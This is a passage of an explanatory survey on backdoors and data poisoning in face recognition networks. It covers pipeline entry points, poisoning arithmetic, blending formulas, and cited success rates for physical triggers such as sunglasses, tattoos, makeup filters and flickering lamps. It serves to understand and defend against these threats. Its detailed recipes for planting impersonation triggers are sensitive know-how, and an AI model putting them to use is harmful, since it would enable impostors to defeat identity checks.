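# Training-time manipulation of face recognition models and the malicious behaviours it produces

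## How face recognition works and where its training can be tampered with

Face recognition is the automatic comparison of faces in images, usually to confirm that a person is who they claim to be or to identify an unknown person. Phones and laptops use it to unlock, airports use it at automated passport gates, and police forces use it to search photographs and camera footage for people of interest. Modern systems compare faces with deep neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical settings called weights. A training procedure uses a large collection of labelled face photographs to adjust these weights gradually until the network can tell the people in the collection apart.

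Anyone who controls the photographs, the training procedure or the finished weights can therefore build in behaviour that the user never asked for. Users seldom train the model themselves. *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* (2022) points out that training takes computing power that ordinary businesses often lack. A police force or border agency will typically get its model from a vendor that trains and supplies it. A manipulated model may identify one person as another, fail to recognise someone, or search for a person the user never listed, and still score normally on ordinary tests.

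Researchers have built such models in the laboratory many times, but there is no evidence of their use elsewhere. Unnervik (2024) knew of no case when he wrote *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*, his doctoral thesis from the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, but he added that there was also no way to prove one.

### From camera image to match

A face recognition system is a chain of separate programs. In *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) built and attacked one that handles uncontrolled images, such as those from a camera at a street gate. An image passes through it as follows.

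1. Detection. A neural network scans an image of 640 by 640 pixels. For each face it outputs a surrounding box and the positions of five landmarks: the two eyes, the nose and the two corners of the mouth.
2. Alignment. Ordinary geometry, with no neural network, crops the face and warps it to a standard pose. In a crop of 112 by 112 pixels the eyes always land on the same two points, (34, 38) and (78, 38).
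3. Spoof check. A second network looks at a crop of 224 by 224 pixels and scores it as live or fake, so that the system can reject a printed photo, a screen or a mask.
4. Embedding. A third network, the feature extractor, turns the aligned face into a list of 512 numbers, its embedding.
5. Matching. A simple calculation compares the new embedding with one or more stored embeddings and declares a match or no match.

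The spoof check is needed because a good feature extractor recognises a picture of a person as that person. Unnervik notes that this is useful for tagging photos but makes a door lock insecure. Some systems also have a quality check that rejects poor images, but according to Le Roux and colleagues it rarely suits forensic or street footage. The detector, the spoof check and the feature extractor are all trained networks, so an attacker can plant a behaviour in any of them, but an attack on one still has to get past the others.

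Photographs of the same person should give embeddings that lie close together, and those of different people should be far apart. The useful information is in these distances, and a single number in an embedding has no readable meaning.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

The stored faces of known people form the gallery, and the new face is the probe. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

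$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Many systems instead use the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity and so ranges from 0 to 2. The system classifies two faces as the same person if their similarity is above a chosen threshold, or if their distance is below one.

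A passport gate performs one-to-one verification by comparing the traveller with the photograph in the passport. In one-to-many search, the system compares a probe with every face in the gallery, as when an airport checks camera images against a watchlist. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) also describes using face recognition without a gallery to link two sightings of the same unknown person by different street cameras.

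The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it wrongly rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the first and raises the second. The one-to-one test in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) therefore treats both rates as functions of the threshold. NIST has since split the programme into separate recognition and analysis evaluations, known as FRTE and FATE. The trade press covers vendors' rankings. For example, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported that a new algorithm from the developer ROC had the fourth-lowest false non-match rate when comparing pairs of mugshots.

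Searching a larger gallery makes false matches more likely, because each stored face is another chance of one. If the false match rate is 1 in 10,000 and the comparisons are independent, a probe of someone who is not in the gallery has about a 10% chance of matching somebody in a gallery of 1,000, and about a 63% chance in a gallery of 10,000. NIST's one-to-many test, *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), therefore treats the false positive rate as depending on the number of enrolled people as well as the threshold. It also distinguishes identification, where the threshold is above zero and the system returns only candidates that clear it, from investigation, where the threshold is zero and an examiner reviews the nearest candidates however poor the matches are. An attacker who wants to be missed only has to score below the threshold in identification, but must stay off the list of nearest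 candidates in investigation.

False matches harm people even when nobody has tampered with the model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, as of March 2026, that followed a misidentification by face recognition. Porcha Woodruff, eight months pregnant, spent 11 hours in detention over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. To an outside observer, a false match caused by tampering would look much like one of these mistakes.

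### Why deployed models are open-set

The simplest recognition model is closed-set. It has one output for each person in its training data and picks the output with the highest score. Such a model is of little use at a border, because the vendor finishes training long before anyone knows who will travel or who will be on the watchlist, and adding each new person would require retraining. Deployed systems are therefore open-set, meaning they compare people the model was never trained on. The model produces only embeddings, and the user enrols a new person by storing one.

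Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024) observe in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* that most published work on planted behaviours in face recognition treats the task as closed-set, and Le Roux and colleagues make the same complaint. Unnervik also found closed-set models much quicker and less delicate to train. A high success rate against a closed-set model is therefore weak evidence about the models that border agencies and police forces run.

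Training an open-set model takes a loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce) that produces well-separated embeddings. A family of them called large-margin losses is now standard, and the best-known member comes from Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*. During training, an extra layer sits on top of the feature extractor. It holds one direction, or centre, for each person in the training data. Deng and colleagues scale every embedding and every centre to the same length, so that only the angles between them count. For one image of person *y*, the loss can be written as

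$$\ell=\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{j\neq y}\exp\bigl(s\,[\cos\theta_j-\cos(\theta_y+m)]\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Training reduces the average of this quantity over a batch of images. θ_y is the angle between the image's embedding and the labelled person's centre, and θⱼ is the angle between the embedding and the centre of some other person *j*. The scale *s* is 64. The margin *m* is 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), and it makes the embedding count as further from the labelled person's centre than it is.

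The margin keeps training pulling an embedding towards its own centre even when the correct person already scores highest. For example, an embedding might lie 30 degrees from its own centre, which is about where Deng and colleagues found the angles at the end of training, and 60 degrees from the only other centre. Without the margin, the correct person scores 64 × cos 30° = 55.4 and the other person scores 64 × cos 60° = 32, so the loss is practically zero and training barely moves the embedding. With the margin, the correct person's score drops to 33.3 and the loss is about 0.24, so training continues to move the embedding closer to its centre. Repeated over millions of images, this produces tight clusters with wide gaps between them, and the clustering carries over to new faces.

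One of the training sets in the ArcFace experiments held 5.8 million images of about 85,000 people. After training, the developers discard the layer of centres and keep only the feature extractor, a 250-megabyte file for the larger of their two networks. A user who receives that file gets no list of the people in the training set and no outputs labelled with their names.

### Poisoning, backdoors and adversarial examples

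Data poisoning means altering or adding training data so that the trained model misbehaves. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in the model that appears only on inputs the attacker chose. These inputs often contain a trigger, which is a pattern, object or facial feature that activates the backdoor. Poisoning is a common way to plant a backdoor, but an attacker with access to the model's weights can also edit them directly, as Zehavi and colleagues did. Poisoning can also make the model worse overall without planting a backdoor.

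An adversarial example changes the input without changing the model. The attacker takes a model whose training was not tampered with, searches for a pattern that confuses it, and adds the pattern to an image or wears it, for instance on the frames of a pair of glasses. *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021) describes the aim as hiding the attacker's identity or, more often, impersonating somebody else. Holding up a printed photograph of the victim also leaves the model unchanged.

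An adversarial attacker has to use whatever pattern the search finds, which may look odd, while someone planting a backdoor chooses the trigger beforehand and can pick something inconspicuous. Unnervik's examples include a headband, a tattoo and an ordinary pair of glasses. The attacks also differ in timing. In *FIDA*, a study of backdoors in face models that learn from unlabelled images, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) note that a backdoor enters during training and stays inactive until its trigger appears.

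Some attacks make a lasting change to the system without altering the model's training or weights. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes one in which an insider enrols while wearing an adversarial pattern. The gallery then stores a corrupted embedding, and anyone who later wears the pattern matches the insider.

### Points of entry

Unnervik outlines an ordinary way to build and deploy a face recognition system. One institution collects face images from web pages and labels them automatically with an existing recognition model. A second downloads the collection, trains its own model and publishes it. A third downloads that model, runs some performance tests and puts it into service. Dishonesty at the first or second institution, or at a company that hosts the files, would affect the system the third institution uses.

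The people who collect, label or publish training images have the least power to tamper with a model. They can alter some of the images and labels, but they do not control the training. A contractor or cloud company that runs the training has more power, because it can also change the loss function. Le Roux and colleagues model these two situations separately and let the dishonest trainer use poisoned data as well.

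An attacker can also tamper with a pretrained model and offer it for download, which takes little effort. Zehavi and colleagues imagine someone who downloads a popular public model, edits its last layer and uploads the result as a version "fine-tuned" for a special purpose. Honest fine-tuning, the retraining of a finished model for a new task, also commonly changes only the last layers, so the edit attracts no suspicion. Unnervik and colleagues consider a third party's pretrained model a risk even if the user fine-tunes it further. Model files can also contain malicious code, and Unnervik cites a security firm that found around a hundred examples on Hugging Face, a large public library of models. Safer file formats address malicious code, but not behaviour that exists only in the model's weights.

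An insider may join the team that gathers the data or trains the model, or may belong to the user's own staff and enrol a face on somebody else's behalf. *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* describes the second kind of insider as someone who knows the security procedures.

The vendor has all of these powers. Chen and colleagues assume an untrusted provider who can retrain the model at will but knows nothing about the customer's data or later use of it. A vendor that installs the whole system for a police force would know much more, perhaps including the threshold.

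*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* questions whether these attacks are practical, arguing that attackers often know nothing about the target system and have no authority to change the training data of an existing model. This objection is fair for a lone outsider attacking a commercial product, but it is much weaker when the training images come from the open web, and it does not apply to a contractor, insider or vendor who already has access.

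### What an attacker can plant

The behaviours differ in who benefits and in whether someone must wear or show something to trigger them. One behaviour, secret search, comes from outside the usual face recognition products. In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) trained a model that detects copies of known illegal images on people's own devices and can also secretly recognise one target person.

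| Planted behaviour | Effect on the user's system | Who gains | Trigger needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating one person | The attacker matches a chosen victim | An impostor at a passport gate or a locked door | Yes in the attack of Unnervik and colleagues; no in that of Zehavi and colleagues |
| Impersonating anyone | The attacker matches any enrolled person | An intruder who does not know who is enrolled | Yes |
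| Being missed | Two photographs of a chosen person never match | A wanted person, or someone avoiding tracking between cameras | No |
| False linking | Sightings of two different people count as one person | A criminal who wants to appear to be somewhere else | No |
| Secret search | The model picks out a person the user never listed | Whoever supplied the model, or a state behind the supplier | None on the face; Jain and colleagues switch the search on by adding one image to the database |
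| General loss of accuracy | Errors rise for everyone | A saboteur or a competitor | No |

In a variant of the attack in the first row, an insider enrols while wearing the trigger, and from then on anyone wearing the same trigger passes as the insider. Le Roux and colleagues planted this behaviour in feature extractors trained with large-margin losses, but had little success with the attack in the second row, impersonating anyone.

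The entry in the last column largely determines where an attack is practical. A person can walk past a street camera in a headband without being asked to remove it, but a border officer can ask a traveller to take off glasses and other accessories. Zehavi and colleagues give this as a reason to worry about backdoors that respond to a person's natural face. General loss of accuracy is the easiest behaviour for a buyer to catch, since any decent test would show it. The other behaviours can leave average accuracy almost unchanged.

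### A worked example from Idiap

Unnervik and colleagues illustrate the first row of the table with a backdoored open-set model in which Bruce Lee is the impostor, Rowan Atkinson is the victim and a checkerboard pattern is the trigger. In their experiments, they plant such backdoors by poisoning the training data, so that the model identifies the impostor as the victim when the trigger is present and identifies both correctly when it is absent. A distance below the threshold of 0.25 counts as a match.

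| | Atkinson | Lee | Lee with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from a photograph of Atkinson | 0.12 | 1.32 | 0.19 |
| Distance from a photograph of Lee | 1.11 | 0.09 | 0.87 |

In the first two columns, the model recognises both men correctly. Each man's distance from himself is well below the threshold of 0.25, and Lee's distance from Atkinson is 1.32, more than five times the threshold. When the checkerboard appears, that distance falls to 0.19 and the system accepts Lee as Atkinson. Lee's distance from himself is now 0.87, so the system also fails to recognise him as Lee. The same trigger therefore produces both a false match and a false non-match. If these are cosine distances, the measure Unnervik and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, the angle between Lee's embedding and Atkinson's shrinks from about 109 degrees to about 36, below the 41 degrees that corresponds to the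 threshold. The checkerboard would make little difference to a clean model's results.

A threshold of 0.15 would have stopped this attempt and still accepted both genuine pairs, but these figures illustrate a mechanism and are not averages. Photographs of one person taken years apart can be much further apart than 0.12, so such a strict threshold would reject many honest travellers. The user would also have no reason to tighten the threshold, because an ordinary test contains no checkerboards and measures only the first two columns. The same group's defence therefore monitors the model while it is in use and compares its embeddings with those of a second model.

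## Planting a trigger through poisoned training images

An attacker can plant a backdoor like the one in the Bruce Lee example using only altered photographs. The attacker gets them into the training set, and whoever trains the model unknowingly builds in the backdoor. The usual method is BadNets, which Tianyu Gu and colleagues introduced. In one of their demonstrations, a model trained to respond to a yellow square misread a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) applied the same method to faces in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*.

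### How a network learns the trigger

For a closed-set model, the recipe runs as follows.

1. The attacker picks a trigger, such as a pair of glasses, and a target, the person whose name the model should output whenever the trigger appears.
2. The attacker adds the trigger to photographs of several other people and labels all of them with the target's name.
3. The poisoned photographs go into the training set among the clean ones. Fifty of them among 9,950 clean photographs make a poison rate of 0.5%.
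4. The trainer trains the model in the ordinary way.
5. Once the model is in use, the attacker puts on the glasses and the model outputs the target's name.

Nothing in step 4 differs from honest training. For each image, the model computes a probability for every person in the training set. The loss on an image is the negative logarithm of the probability of the labelled person, and training reduces the total over all images. Wenger and colleagues write this total as two sums:

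$$L=\sum_{i}\ell(x_i,\,y_i)+\sum_{j}\ell(x'_j,\,y_t)$$

The left sum covers the clean images, each with its true label *yᵢ*, and the right sum covers the poisoned images, which all carry the target's label *yₜ*. The training program does not distinguish between the clean and poisoned images.

Suppose training is well under way. A typical clean image gives the right person a probability of 0.97, while a typical poisoned image gives the target 0.001. The losses are 0.03 and 6.9, so one poisoned photograph adds as much to the total loss as about 230 clean ones, and training keeps adjusting the weights until the poisoned losses fall. The network could memorise each poisoned photograph separately, but learning to associate the glasses with the target lowers all these losses at once, because the glasses appear in every poisoned photograph while the faces, poses and backgrounds vary. This barely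 raises the loss on clean images, which do not contain those glasses. The finished model still recognises faces normally, but it identifies a person wearing the glasses as the target.

A trainer watching the process would notice little. In Wenger and colleagues' experiments, the loss on clean images fell in much the same way with and without a backdoor. The learning rates (which set the size of each adjustment to the weights) that worked for the clean images also worked for planting the backdoor.

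The number of poisoned images an attacker needs depends partly on where they lie relative to the clean ones. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Eminence in Shadow* that a few relabelled images in the sparse gap between two people's clusters can move the boundary between them a long way. They found that an image in the gap changed the model's weights about ten times as much as one inside a cluster. Their attack computes a faint trigger that pushes images into the gaps, and it passed 90% success at poison rates of 0.01% or less, compared with the 7% they list for BadNets. An attacker who wants to use an ordinary pair of glasses as the trigger cannot design it this way and usually needs more images.

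### Blending a trigger into a photograph

An attacker working on a computer adds the trigger by mixing two images. If *x* is the original photograph, *p* is a picture of the trigger and *m* is the trigger's opacity at each pixel, the poisoned photograph is

$$x'=(1-m)\,x+m\,p$$

The opacity *m* is 0 where the trigger does not cover the face and 1 where it hides the face completely. Suppose a cheek pixel has a brightness of 200, on a scale from 0 to 255, and a dark spectacle frame has a brightness of 40. With *m* = 1, the new pixel has a brightness of 40, as if the person were wearing the glasses. With *m* = 0.2, it is 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 40 = 168, which looks like a light shadow. With *m* = 0.02, it is 196.8, a change hardly anyone would notice. A sticker has an opacity of 1 inside a small square and 0 everywhere else, while a watermark has the same low opacity across the whole picture.

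An attacker can make the trigger faint in the training images, to hide it from people who check the data, and show it much more strongly in the attack. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), a different group from the one behind *FIDA*, blended a Hello Kitty cartoon into 115 training photographs at 2% opacity. The finished model identified other faces as the target 37% of the time when the cartoon covered them at 10% opacity, and 83% of the time at 20%.

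### False labels and correct labels

The method described so far is poison-label poisoning, which Feng and colleagues call dirty-label. Its weakness is that anyone who opens the target's folder will find photographs of other people. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to photographs of the target, so every label is correct and a reviewer has much less to find.

Correct labels also make the model much less likely to learn the trigger. The model can already identify the target from the face, so the loss on a poisoned photograph is low from the start and the trigger does little to reduce it. A clean-label attacker has to make the trigger easier to learn than the face, or alter the face enough that the trigger helps the model identify the target.

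Clean-label attacks often fail on faces. *MakeupAttack* (Sun, Jing and colleagues, 2024) compared several published attacks on photographs of 62 public figures from the PubFig collection, averaging the results over three network designs. The poison-label attacks, BadNets and blending, succeeded on every attempt. Of the clean-label attacks, SIG, which adds a wave of light and dark stripes, succeeded 11% of the time, and Refool, which adds a faint reflection as if through glass, 25%. On a larger set of 270 people, SIG reached 49% and Refool 68%, though results varied widely between networks. Refool can do far better in other settings, as Feng and colleagues list it as passing 90% at a poison rate of 0.57%. Sun and colleagues attribute the poor results on faces to how much photographs of one person vary in lighting, pose and expression, which may lead the network to treat a weak trigger as one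 more variation.

The share of poisoned images may explain part of the gap. A clean-label attacker can alter only the target's own photographs. The dataset has 72 images of each of 62 people, so the attacker can poison at most 72 of 4,464 images, or 1.6%. The standard poison rate in these experiments was 10%.

### Fifty-seven images and a pair of sunglasses

The best-known evidence that a few images are enough comes from the same experiments by Chen and colleagues. Their attacker knows nothing about the model or the rest of the training data and can only add images, as a dishonest member of a data collection team could. Chen and colleagues trained a face network called DeepID from scratch on about 600,000 YouTube video frames of 1,283 people. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the target a probability above 0.85.

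| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen photograph, with slight noise | 5 | 100% |
| Random coloured dots over the whole image, at 20% opacity in training and 50% in the attack | 115 | 97% |
| Medium purple sunglasses, opaque | 57 | Above 90% |
| Medium purple sunglasses, at 20% opacity in training and opaque in the attack | 57 | Above 90% |
| Large black-framed glasses, at 20% opacity in training and opaque in the attack | 57 | 7% |

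The models with glasses triggers identified 97.5% to 98% of clean images correctly, against 97.83% for a model trained without poisoned images, so an accuracy test would not have exposed them. Glasses other than the trigger never set off the backdoor. The purple sunglasses probably worked better than the black frames because they cover more of the face around the eyes, which gives the network a larger change to learn from. With 577 poisoned images, every pair used as a trigger set off the backdoor more than 90% of the time, even when it was faint in the training images.

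The 100% in the top row is less impressive than it looks because the attack images were the training photograph with different noise, which changed each pixel by at most 5 brightness levels. A new photograph of the same man would be a much harder test.

The 57 poisoned images are about one in ten thousand of the 600,000 in the dataset, but they all go into the target's folder. The average person in the data had about 470 images, so the poison would make up roughly a tenth of that folder. A reviewer who sampled the whole dataset at random would almost certainly miss it, while one who looked through the target's folder would have a fair chance of spotting it, at least if the trigger were opaque sunglasses. Counting the images in each folder would not reveal the poison, because the counts already varied widely.

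Chen and colleagues also tried real glasses. They photographed five friends from five angles, each wearing a pair of sunglasses and then a pair of reading glasses, which gave 50 pictures. Each test used one person the model had not seen in training, and the training set included photographs of the other four and digitally edited faces. With the sunglasses, two of the five people succeeded from every angle after 40 poisoned images, while the other three still failed from some angles after 200. The attack was harder with the reading glasses, but after 80 poisoned images each person succeeded from at least one angle. Each success rate is based on only five photographs.

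Starting from an unpoisoned model gave limited protection. Chen and colleagues kept all but the last layer of VGG-Face, a public face network, and trained a new last layer on poisoned data. The opaque purple sunglasses now needed 230 poisoned images to pass 90%, and the faint version needed about 1,150. The random dots became easier to plant, needing only 11 images to reach almost 100%.

### Objects in front of a camera

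Wenger and colleagues considered the evidence on real glasses mixed and ran a larger test. Ten volunteers posed for 3,205 phone photographs, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven ordinary objects; 535 of the photographs showed no object. The researchers took three networks that others had trained on faces, replaced the last layer and retrained the last two layers. They set the poison rate at 25% and used each volunteer in turn as the target.

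| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Outline face tattoo | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Filled-in face tattoo | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

The figures are average attack success rates, and VGG16, DenseNet and ResNet50 are the three network designs. Wenger and colleagues summarise the rates as above 90% for every object except the earrings, but white tape reached only 81% on DenseNet. Accuracy on clean photographs was at least 90% for the six successful objects. With earrings as the trigger, the attack worked badly and DenseNet also identified only 63% of clean photographs correctly, which anyone testing the model would notice.

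The earrings failed because of where they are worn. Their size does not explain it, since the tattoos were about as small. Wenger and colleagues mapped which parts of an image contributed most to the network's decision, and found that it relied on the middle of the face even when trained with earrings as the trigger. They then moved the objects digitally. Earrings worked 99% of the time on the face and 69% off it. Moving the bandana off the face lowered its success rate from 98% to 72%, and moving the sunglasses lowered theirs from 99% to 81%. A network that has learned to tell people apart by their eyes, nose and mouth extracts little information from the edges of the picture. Retraining two layers does little to change that, so an attacker has to put the trigger on the face, where an official is most likely to see it.

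Wenger and colleagues also tested attackers with fewer resources. In one test, they combined photographs of their ten volunteers with those of 65 public figures from PubFig, poisoned a quarter of the volunteers' photographs and made one of the public figures the target. The sunglasses, bandana and tattoos still succeeded at least 97% of the time, the dots 85% and the white tape 68%. People wearing real sunglasses or bandanas could also set off the backdoor when the researchers had only pasted these objects into the training images by computer. Chen and colleagues had needed a mixture of real and edited photographs for this. The larger objects still worked despite blurring, compression and camera noise. Four existing defences failed against these backdoors.

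A poison rate of 25%, which would seem unattainable in a collection of millions, mostly reflects how small this training set was. About 430 of the clean photographs were used for training, so 25% comes to around 140 poisoned ones, the same order of magnitude as in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The number of poisoned images is more informative here than the percentage, although 140 might not be enough among millions.

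In *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, Xue, He and colleagues (2021) object that Wenger and colleagues' tests favoured the attacker, because subjects faced the camera at a suitable distance and the triggers looked almost the same as in training. They tested both good and difficult conditions on a VGGFace model retrained to identify 100 people. With a black square of 6 by 6 centimetres stuck to the attacker's forehead, the attack succeeded 91% of the time in good conditions but 5% of the time with difficult angles, distances and lighting. The success rate fell from 96% to 11% with a black triangle, and from 96% to 9% with a pair of black-framed glasses.

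To make the attack more reliable in difficult conditions, Xue and colleagues varied the poisoned images during training. In every round, each poisoned image had a 50% chance of being turned, resized, brightened or otherwise altered to imitate what a camera might record. Success in difficult conditions rose to 78% for the square, 82% for the triangle and 79% for the glasses. They report that 50 poisoned images among 10,000 were enough. They describe the attack as data poisoning, but someone who can only contribute photographs cannot alter them again in each round, as a vendor or training contractor could. Such a contributor could submit many altered copies in advance, but this would require more poisoned images and was not tested.

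Triggers can be natural-looking objects, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) describes a method that defenders can use to identify the trigger object in a backdoored network. The method's top five guesses included the right object 74% of the time, compared with 56% for trying objects one after another.

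### Expressions, filters and makeup

Border officers can ask a traveller to take off sunglasses or a hat, so some researchers have looked for triggers in the face itself. In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) tested filters from FaceApp, a phone app that can make a person look older, younger, made-up or smiling. They also tested natural expressions, such as a smile or raised eyebrows. In both cases, the user outsources training to a dishonest trainer, who adds mislabelled images without changing the training method.

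| Trigger | Success at the lower poison rate | Success at the higher poison rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old-age filter | 70% | 85% |
| Young-age filter | 67% | 95% |
| Makeup filter | 58% | 68% |
| Smile filter | 82% | 89% |
| Natural smile | 70% | 90% |
| Raised eyebrows | 40% | 70% |
| Narrowed eyes | 70% | 60% |
| Slightly open mouth | 30% | 80% |

The poison rates were 10% and 15% for the filters and 33% and 50% for the expressions. The filter experiment used 10 celebrities, and the trigger let only one chosen person pass as one chosen victim. A filter changes between 78% and 88% of the pixels, but only slightly, so the result still looks like an ordinary social media picture. An attacker could use such a trigger on a website that checks profile photographs, but not in front of a camera, where they have to present a real face.

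The expressions would work at a passport gate, but the evidence for them is thin. Each success rate rests on 10 test images, so the apparent drop from 70% to 60% for narrowed eyes amounts to a single photograph. The data set had at most 35 pictures of each person, and a third to a half of the training images were poisoned. A buyer could also notice the trigger in testing, because in this version anyone who makes the expression matches the victim. Sarkar and colleagues measured normal accuracy only on photographs without the trigger expression, where it stayed between 86% and 96%. A buyer's test photographs would surely include people smiling, and the model would give all of them the same name. Narrowing the eyes in a particular way might be rare enough to escape notice, but it was also harder for the network to learn reliably.

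Sun and colleagues considered the results of *FaceHack* weak and designed MakeupAttack to combine a natural look with a high success rate. A separate network, the generator, copies the makeup style of a reference photograph onto another person's face. The attacker runs the generator on 10% of the training images and labels them with the target's name. During training, the attacker periodically uses the partly trained face model to adjust the generator so that made-up faces produce features closer to the target's, then regenerates the poisoned images. Different training photographs get different reference styles, which makes the poisoned images harder to detect as a group. In the attack itself, the generator uses only the most common style.

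On the 62 public figures, the average success rate over three networks was 96%. On 270 people with 500 photographs each, it was 99.8%. Accuracy on clean images stayed within about 2 percentage points of a clean model's.

The attack needs more access than Sun and colleagues imply by calling it black-box, which means that the attacker can query the model but not look inside it. The attacker has to access the model repeatedly during training, compare its internal features and swap images in the training set. A training platform could do this, but someone who only uploads photographs could not. Repeatedly adjusting the generator makes little difference, however. With a generator fixed in advance, the success rate was still 95% on the smaller set and 99.7% on the larger one, so someone who could poison the data only once would do nearly as well.

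*MakeupAttack*'s main experiments apply the makeup digitally, so a person applying it by hand would have to reproduce the style closely enough for the trigger to work on camera. *FaceHack*'s natural smiles avoid this problem because they come from real photographs. Defence researchers still take MakeupAttack seriously, and *From Detection to Correction* (2025) uses it as an example of a trigger that goes beyond patches and stickers.

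### Stripes from a flickering lamp

An attacker can also put the trigger in the lighting. In *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) exploited the way most phone cameras record a picture, one line of pixels after another. A lamp that switches on and off during the exposure makes some lines bright and others dark. The camera in their simulation reads 75,000 lines a second, so a lamp flickering 345 times a second makes a stripe pattern that repeats about every 217 lines. People cannot see flicker much above 70 times a second, so the lamp looks steady to them. Red, green and blue LEDs flickering at different rates produce coloured stripes.

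The attacker installs the lamp where the victim will register their face, for example in an office. The registration photographs then show stripes and are labelled with the victim's correct name, which makes this a clean-label attack. Later the attacker stands under a similar lamp and tries to pass as the victim. The attacker must control the lighting on both occasions but does not need access to the database or knowledge of the recognition model. Li and colleagues chose the flicker rates by an automated search on a public model, and the same settings worked on other models.

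Clean-label poisoning of faces is harder than poison-label poisoning, but it can work. In one set of simulations, Li and colleagues had the user retrain the model when new people registered. They gave the attacker up to three attempts and striped 20 of the victim's 40 training photographs. Coloured stripes succeeded 89% of the time on a model with 105 people and 86% on one with 1,283, while stripes without colour succeeded 77% and 73% of the time. Sun and colleagues found a success rate of only 11% for SIG, another clean-label attack with stripes. The three attempts and the large share of striped victim photographs probably account for some of the difference.

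In the other set of simulations, the model never changes and the system compares two photographs. When both had coloured stripes, the system accepted different people as the same person 82% of the time on the public model SphereFace, 88% on Baidu's commercial service and 85% on one named Clarify. These rates are high for commercial products, but the attack only puts a tainted photograph in the gallery, like an insider who enrols while wearing an adversarial pattern. The results show that an unaltered model can match two different people's faces under the same strange light, and are no evidence about poisoned training.

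The real-world test also used systems that compare photographs without retraining. Five participants formed ten pairs, and two phone models served as cameras, with the lamp about half a metre from the phone. The success rate fell to between 10% and 40%, even with three attempts. In one configuration, it was 20% with the lamp a metre from the phone and zero at a metre and a half. Li and colleagues suggest using brighter lamps, or several at once. Until someone shows that this works, the attack is limited to cameras at close range, such as those on a phone or desk, and can't be used against a camera on a street pole.

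A lamp has the advantage that the attacker can switch it off. *FIGhost* (2025) uses fluorescent ink as the trigger for backdoors in models that read traffic signs. It criticises earlier physical triggers because they affect everything that passes and somebody has to remove them by hand. This matters less for face recognition, where the attacker usually wears the trigger and can take it off.

### What results from small closed-set models can support

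Almost all the poisoning experiments above use closed-set classifiers, and most of these are trained to recognise few people: ten in Wenger and colleagues' main tests, 62 and 270 in MakeupAttack, and 100 in Xue and colleagues' tests. A model with ten outputs assigns every face to one of ten people, and Wenger and colleagues' clean models gave the target's name for about 10% of images by chance. An open-set model at a border has no output for the victim.

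Another difficulty is that the backdoor may be in a part of the network that a border agency never receives. When Chen and colleagues poisoned VGG-Face, they retrained only the last layer, which converts features into names. Developers of an open-set model discard that layer before delivery, which would remove the backdoor. Wenger and colleagues retrained two layers and Xue and colleagues three, so at least some of what they planted may also be in the discarded layer. The success rates from these studies therefore can't be used as estimates for an open-set system.

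They remain good evidence about closed-set systems, such as an office door that recognises only a fixed list of employees. Chen and colleagues had this kind of system in mind, and their data covered 1,283 people, comparable to the staff of a sizeable company. The camera results are also useful beyond classifiers. A trigger at the edge of the face, or one visible only at a difficult angle, gives any face network a weaker signal, and an attacker who can vary the poisoned training images can recover much of the lost effectiveness.

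The difficulty about layers does not apply to Chen and colleagues' main experiment, because they trained the whole of DeepID on the poisoned data. This training can change the features, which are what an open-set customer receives. A trigger learned this way still may not work for people who enrol after training, and the mixed results of Le Roux and colleagues suggest that this depends on the attack.

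## Poisoned photographs from the public and from users

In Chen and colleagues' sunglasses attack, the attacker belonged to the team that collected the training data. People outside that team can also get altered photographs into a face recognition system. A stranger can take over web pages that a public dataset links to, people can alter the photographs they post of themselves online, and an impostor can stand in front of a camera whose system updates its stored faces.

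The effect of a poisoned photograph depends on how it is used. In *SoK*, a survey of tools that people use against face recognition, Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021) distinguish training images, which shape the feature extractor, from reference images, which fill the gallery. Citing the US Government Accountability Office, they report that training images often come from a mix of academic datasets, companies' own data and pictures scraped from social media. Reference images generally come from the internet or from government databases, such as those for passports and driving licences. A poisoned training image can change the model for every customer, but a poisoned reference image affects only one person's entry in one gallery.

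### Expired domains behind public face datasets

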